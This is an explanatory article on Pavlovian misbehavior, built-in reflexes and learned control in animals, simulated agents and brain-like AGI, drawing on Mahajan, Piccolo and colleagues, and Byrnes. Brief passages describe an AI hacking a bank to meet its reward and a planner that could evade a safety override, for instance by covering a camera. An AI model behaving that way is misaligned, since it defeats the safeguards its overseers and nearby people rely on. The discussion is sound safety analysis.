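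Surprise and lack of control often occur together, but not always. If one action wins 60% of the time and another wins 40%, a person has some control, yet the outcomes remain surprising. In this case, Dorfman and Gershman's weight would eventually fall, while Mahajan and colleagues' weight could stay high. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and they cite research suggesting that control matters more than predictability.

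Neither proposal easily explains the most persistent pigeons. A bird under the penalty has complete control over its food, and each action always has the same result. Under both proposals, the weight should therefore fall and the pecking should stop, as it nearly did for Sanabria and colleagues' birds. Yet some of Williams and Williams's birds pecked for more than 1,000 trials. Dorfman and Gershman list negative automaintenance among the findings their model does not yet explain.

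### Combining values instead of adding a bias

Mahajan's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), proposes an alternative to adding a Pavlovian bonus. An agent could learn separate action values for each of its needs, such as food, water and safety, and combine them according to its current priorities.

Adding these values together can lead to bad choices. In the thesis's example, an agent makes two choices to obtain two kinds of juice, which matter equally to it. The best it can do is 3.5 if it first goes left and 4.5 if it first goes right. But if it learns each juice's values separately and adds them with equal weights, both directions come out at 5, so it has no preference. The totals are too high because each juice's values assume that the agent will make its second choice for that juice alone, and it cannot do so for both.

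Mahajan's solution builds on work in control theory by Emanuel Todorov. The agent has a default policy, which is a set of probabilities for its actions, and it pays a penalty for departing from it. The combined value of an action is:

Q = τ log(w₁e^(Q₁/τ) + w₂e^(Q₂/τ) + ...)

Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the separate values of the action, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the agent's priorities, which add up to 1. The number τ (tau) sets the size of the penalty. When τ is small, the result is close to the largest of the separate values. According to a theorem the thesis takes from earlier work, these combined values are optimal if the agent's overall reward combines the individual rewards by the same formula. The agent can then change its priorities without relearning everything. In a simulated maze where the most important of three goals changed every 1,000 attempts, this agent collected more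 reward than agents using the other methods Mahajan tested.

The weights in this formula set how much each outcome matters, whereas ω sets how much an innate response counts relative to what the agent has learned. The agent in the thesis also learns what every action yields for each kind of reward, and no action gets a bonus beyond those learned results.

For a pigeon under the penalty, all the values for food would reflect that pecking earns nothing, so a lasting tendency to peck could come only from the default policy. If the default is to peck on 90% of trials and τ = 0.2 (equivalent to µ = 5 in the 2006 model), the agent would hold back on 94% of trials. Doubling the value of the grain would raise that share to nearly 100%. In the 2006 model with ω = 0.8, doubling the value of the grain would instead lower the share from 38% to 34%, because a more valuable reward also strengthens the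 pull.

Innate knowledge can also enter through the agent's initial values. Mahajan simulated a mouse that meets an unfamiliar object. The agent had one set of values that initially treated the object as dangerous and another that treated it as neutral, and it weighted the two sets by its estimate of the current threat. It approached and retreated about 336 times in 100,000 steps, while an agent that used only the fearful values did so about 12 times. Real mice also approach and retreat repeatedly.

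The evidence for this proposal consists of simulations and their resemblance to published recordings from mice, so it is still unclear whether brains combine values this way. Mahajan also found that the formula can fit human choices poorly when people are explicitly trying to maximize a weighted sum of rewards.

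## Built-in drives and reflexes in brain-like AI

The most direct attempt to apply these ideas to robotics is a simulated animal that runs from a predator. In *Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots*, Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues gave the animal an innate controller, a habitual one and one that plans. Ben Seymour co-wrote both this paper and the 2006 one, which it cites for the idea that innate responses compete with or bias learned actions. IEEE published the robot paper in 2018 in the proceedings of a 2017 conference on developmental learning and robotics.

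### A prey with three controllers

The prey and the predator moved over a map of small hexagons with obstacles. The predator always headed roughly straight toward the prey, which could move twice for each of the predator's moves. An episode ended when the prey hid behind an obstacle or got more than half the map's width away. Until then, the prey received a penalty on every step, from −1 when the predator was far away to −5 when the predator was within a tenth of the map's width. Piccolo and colleagues treat this penalty as fear or pain.

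The innate controller was a small neural network that chose a direction for the prey to move. Its input was a coarse picture of the prey's own area and the eight around it, each one empty, blocked or occupied by the predator. A genetic algorithm started with 500 random networks and bred new ones, mainly from those that suffered the least, for 15,000 generations. Piccolo and colleagues then froze the network's connections, so the prey's experience could not change them.

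The habit controller learned from prediction errors and stored a preference for each move. The planner stored the last four outcomes of every move it had tried in a given situation. Before acting, it simulated ten five-step sequences for each possible move and usually picked the move with the lowest average penalty.

A threshold rule determined which controller acted. The prey kept a running average of prediction errors in which things turned out worse than the habit learner expected. The innate controller took over when this average fell below −7 and the latest penalty was worse than −3, which meant the predator was within a quarter of the map's width. The rule is meant for sudden threats, but the average moves only a tenth of the way towards each new error. Starting from zero, a steady run of errors of −10 would take 12 steps to push it below −7.

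At other times, the planner acted when surprises were frequent, and habits took over when events matched expectations. One inequality in the printed formula is reversed, which would make the planner act when nothing surprising was happening, but the paper's explanation and results both support the version described here.

This switch works differently from the Pavlovian weight, ω, in the 2006 model. That weight blends the innate pull with the learned preference on every trial, so a strong enough preference can still override the pull. At ω = 0.8, the agent would favor holding back if its learned preference for doing so were more than four times the state value. The prey's switch is like an ω that jumps from 0 to 1. Once it trips, nothing the prey has learned about its moves affects what it does. A switch also saves computation, because the other controllers don't need to compute an action.

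Learned predictions also play opposite roles in the two designs. The pigeon is drawn more strongly to the key as it learns to expect more reward, while the prey's innate controller takes over when learned expectations are badly wrong. The controller should therefore act less often as the prey learns, and Piccolo and colleagues found that it did.

Each controller learned to escape when it worked alone. Adding the innate responses to habits helped early in learning but slightly lowered performance in the long run. Adding the planner to the other two also raised the average reward at first, by 0.19 over the first 300 episodes and by 0.13 over the first 1,000, but eventually lowered it. The planner has no innate bias, so a late drop in performance is weak evidence of Pavlovian misbehavior. Any controller that is less accurate than well-trained habits will lower performance whenever it is in control.

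Piccolo and colleagues conclude that robots with brain-like controllers could develop "psychiatric" malfunctions. They simulated one such malfunction, a conflict between habits and planning. After the prey had learned to flee, the researchers reversed the sign of the rewards, so that staying near the predator was rewarded. They had made the planner harder to activate in one version of the prey, to imitate a theory of obsessive compulsive disorder, and this version kept fleeing longer. The innate controller could not have caused this, because it acts only after a penalty worse than −3, and there were no longer any penalties. The paper also presents such flaws as a possible benefit, since human imperfections like impulsivity might make robots more lifelike.

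### Byrnes's two subsystems

*Two subsystems* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives a broader account of how built-in and learned control work together. It is the latest revision of a post in a series on brain-like AI that began in 2022. The post divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and its outputs are useless at first but improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts and reactions specified by the genome. It sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem, which helps explain why similar learning algorithms lead squirrels to bury nuts and people to seek status.

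The Steering Subsystem can also act by itself. In mice, a circuit that detects a growing dark shape overhead, often a bird diving at them, connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks hardwiring suits actions that an animal needs from birth or must never get wrong. Such a circuit needs its own crude visual processing, because the genome cannot specify which neurons in the visual cortex will end up representing a bird. The Steering Subsystem also has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity.

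Byrnes expects the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at working things out and getting things done, to copy the Learning Subsystem and write their own reward function. They would probably include a drive for curiosity, which he thinks an AGI needs in order to get started, and a reward for whatever they want done, such as increasing a bank balance. By default they would leave out human social instincts, because nobody knows how the brain implements them. An AI rewarded for increasing a bank balance would work well until it became capable enough to find strategies such as hacking the bank.

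Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation learning, so their fairly sensible obedience is little evidence of how agents that learn from reward will behave. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from brain-like AI instead. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to arguments of this kind that a new type of AI might still share a good deal with language models, very likely including neural networks. It also lists training on human feedback among the major steps that led to current models, so reward plays some part in their training too.

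### Three meanings of "drive"

An online commenter has proposed a loose mapping in which the Pavlovian system is the Steering Subsystem and the only original source of value. In this mapping, planning belongs to the Learning Subsystem and habits to its shallower parts.

This translation is only partly right. Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes Pavlovian conditioning as involving both subsystems. Predictors in the Learning Subsystem learn which sights and thoughts come before salt, pain and so on. When they predict one of these, the Steering Subsystem responds with an innate program such as salivation. The translation also treats the Pavlovian system as the source of reward, but in the 2006 model the feeder supplies the reward and the Pavlovian system only learns to expect it.

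The confusion is easy to fall into because "drive" can refer to any of three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What sets it off | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | An outcome, such as eating when hungry | Shapes what the agent learns to want | A curiosity drive |
| Pavlovian response | A learned prediction of something good or bad | Produces a fixed kind of action | A pigeon's peck at a light that signals food |
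| Reflex | A stimulus that needs no learning | Produces a fixed kind of action | A mouse's flight from a dark shape overhead |

The 2006 model concerns only Pavlovian responses. Byrnes defines innate drives as components of the reward function, so they are reward signals. Piccolo and colleagues call their frozen network Pavlovian, but it maps the prey's surroundings directly to a movement, so it is close to a reflex. Learning affects only when the network takes control.

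These mechanisms can overlap in a real brain. Byrnes discusses a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in which rats had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, and the remaining door sometimes opened by itself. The experimenters then disconnected the lever and used drugs to give the rats a strong appetite for salt. Both groups pressed the lever equally often, although how much they pressed depended on their appetite for salt.

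Byrnes suggests that simply being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that the Steering Subsystem responded by encouraging whatever they were thinking of doing. On this account, a learned prediction motivated the rats without favoring any particular action. The 2006 model has no equivalent, because its bonus always goes to an action the modeler has chosen in advance.

Few sources so far explicitly link Pavlovian misbehavior to AI. Mahajan and colleagues put the 2006 equations into artificial agents, and Piccolo and colleagues cited the 2006 paper while building a different kind of controller. The online commenter linked Pavlovian control to Byrnes's scheme. Byrnes's posts on the two subsystems and on incentive learning describe a similar structure but don't use Pavlovian misbehavior as a model of how an AI would fail.

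### Conflicts over goals and conflicts over actions

A pigeon that keeps pecking when pecking loses it the grain it wants is defeating its own goal. An AI that hacks a bank to raise an account balance achieves its goal, so this isn't Pavlovian misbehavior, however much harm it does. The conflict is between the reward function and what the designers intended it to reward.

The 2006 model fits better if designers give a learner a fixed response that serves the same goal as its learning. Suppose a delivery robot has a built-in tendency to approach charging stations, because running out of power would end its deliveries. The robot would be behaving like the pigeon if it kept making a detour to a charger even after learning that the detour made it complete fewer deliveries.

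Byrnes, like Dayan and colleagues, rejects the idea that a rational mind fights a primitive one with different goals. Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two systems, describes people's intelligent neocortex as trapped in a body that an ignorant "old brain" largely controls. Byrnes replies that the neocortex could not want a better future by itself, because all motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. But he also distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which people form by combining those drives with what they learn. His account therefore allows for conflicts between goals, which Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model leaves out.

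Byrnes also doubts that the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental control matters much to the animal. In a 1960 experiment by Logan, rats received food at the end of a hallway only if they took long enough to get there, and they ran too fast at least half the time. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh cited this as evidence against calling the running instrumental. Byrnes thinks the rats imagined food at the end of the hallway and ran to get it. If so, an AI might make the same mistake even without a separate Pavlovian controller. But a persistent innate pull towards food would explain why the rats didn't slow down after losing the food so often, and Byrnes's account doesn't.

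### Whether more training helps

The simulated pigeon continues to misbehave even with more practice. But when an innate drive acts through a reward signal, more training tends to resolve its conflict with a learned goal in the drive's favor. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a learning process that keeps adjusting an agent's value function until it predicts the reward well. If an AI has learned to value something that its reward function does not reward, further training should gradually weaken that value.

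Practice can weaken Pavlovian biases in people. *Cognitive training can reduce automatic avoidance biases* (2026), from the British brain research unit MRC CBU, describes a study in which some participants repeatedly practiced trials where the automatic response was wrong. They then showed much less bias than a control group, especially when they had to act despite an urge to avoid. The benefit did not extend to other tasks. If such practice lowers ω, it seems to do so only for the situation people practiced.

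The designers of an AI can fix this more easily, by editing or removing the built-in part. Byrnes thinks an AGI could probably do without its curiosity drive later in training, because by then it would have learned that seeking information is useful.

### Planning around an override

Dayan and colleagues expect a planner to avoid the harm that an innate response would do, but to do this it has to predict that the response will occur. The planner in the simulated prey could not, because it simulated sequences in which it chose every move. A planner that modeled the switch could avoid its triggers, as a dieter might choose a street without a bakery. The pigeons that moved their pecks to a harmless key also limited the damage, but they may have done so by trial and error.

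Byrnes retells a story about the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who ate watermelon one afternoon on holiday in Sicily and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he went looking for watermelon and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes attributes this to a difference between two kinds of prediction. Predictions of bodily reactions such as nausea fade quickly when the outcome is distant, while predictions of how worthwhile something is extend further ahead. An agent built this way could form a plan that its own reactions then block. It would learn from the experience, as Dickinson did after gagging on the melon. In January 2026, Byrnes added that this account was too simple, because after that experience even thinking about watermelon from a distance would probably make Dickinson nauseous.

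In Byrnes's scheme, the predictors respond to thoughts about plans as well as to sights and sounds, so a built-in reaction could stop a plan while the agent was still considering it. A simple reflex would be easier to evade, because a circuit that detects dark shapes overhead can't recognize a plan to cover the camera. Piccolo and colleagues gave their planner no opportunity to evade the switch, so their simulation can't show how a more capable planner would behave.

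### Fault or safeguard?

An override can be worthwhile even when it reduces performance. In Piccolo and colleagues' work, innate responses reduced the prey's suffering while its habits were still poor, and the paper presents this preference for early safety over later performance as a strategy for safe reinforcement learning. Mahajan's flexible weight also improved safety, and it reduced efficiency less than a fixed weight did. Byrnes's argument about fatal mistakes also applies to machines, because a robot cannot learn from an error that destroys it.

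A fixed response may make things worse in circumstances it wasn't designed for. Dayan and colleagues cite a report that squirrel monkeys bit a restraining leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it, so their response to pain brought on more pain. Threatened animals may also withdraw, freeze or fight, so an engineer who copies animal defenses has to decide which of these a robot should use, and when.

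Sometimes designers want an override even though it reduces the machine's reward. Suppose a robot earns reward for deliveries but has a built-in reflex to stop whenever a person comes close. Each stop delays a delivery, so the reflex is a fault if judged only by the robot's reward, but the engineers and the people nearby want it as a safeguard. A switch would work better here than a blend, because no learned preference could outweigh it once it tripped. But the switch should depend on how close the person is. If it also required surprise, as the prey's switch did, it would trip less often as the robot learned to expect people in its way.
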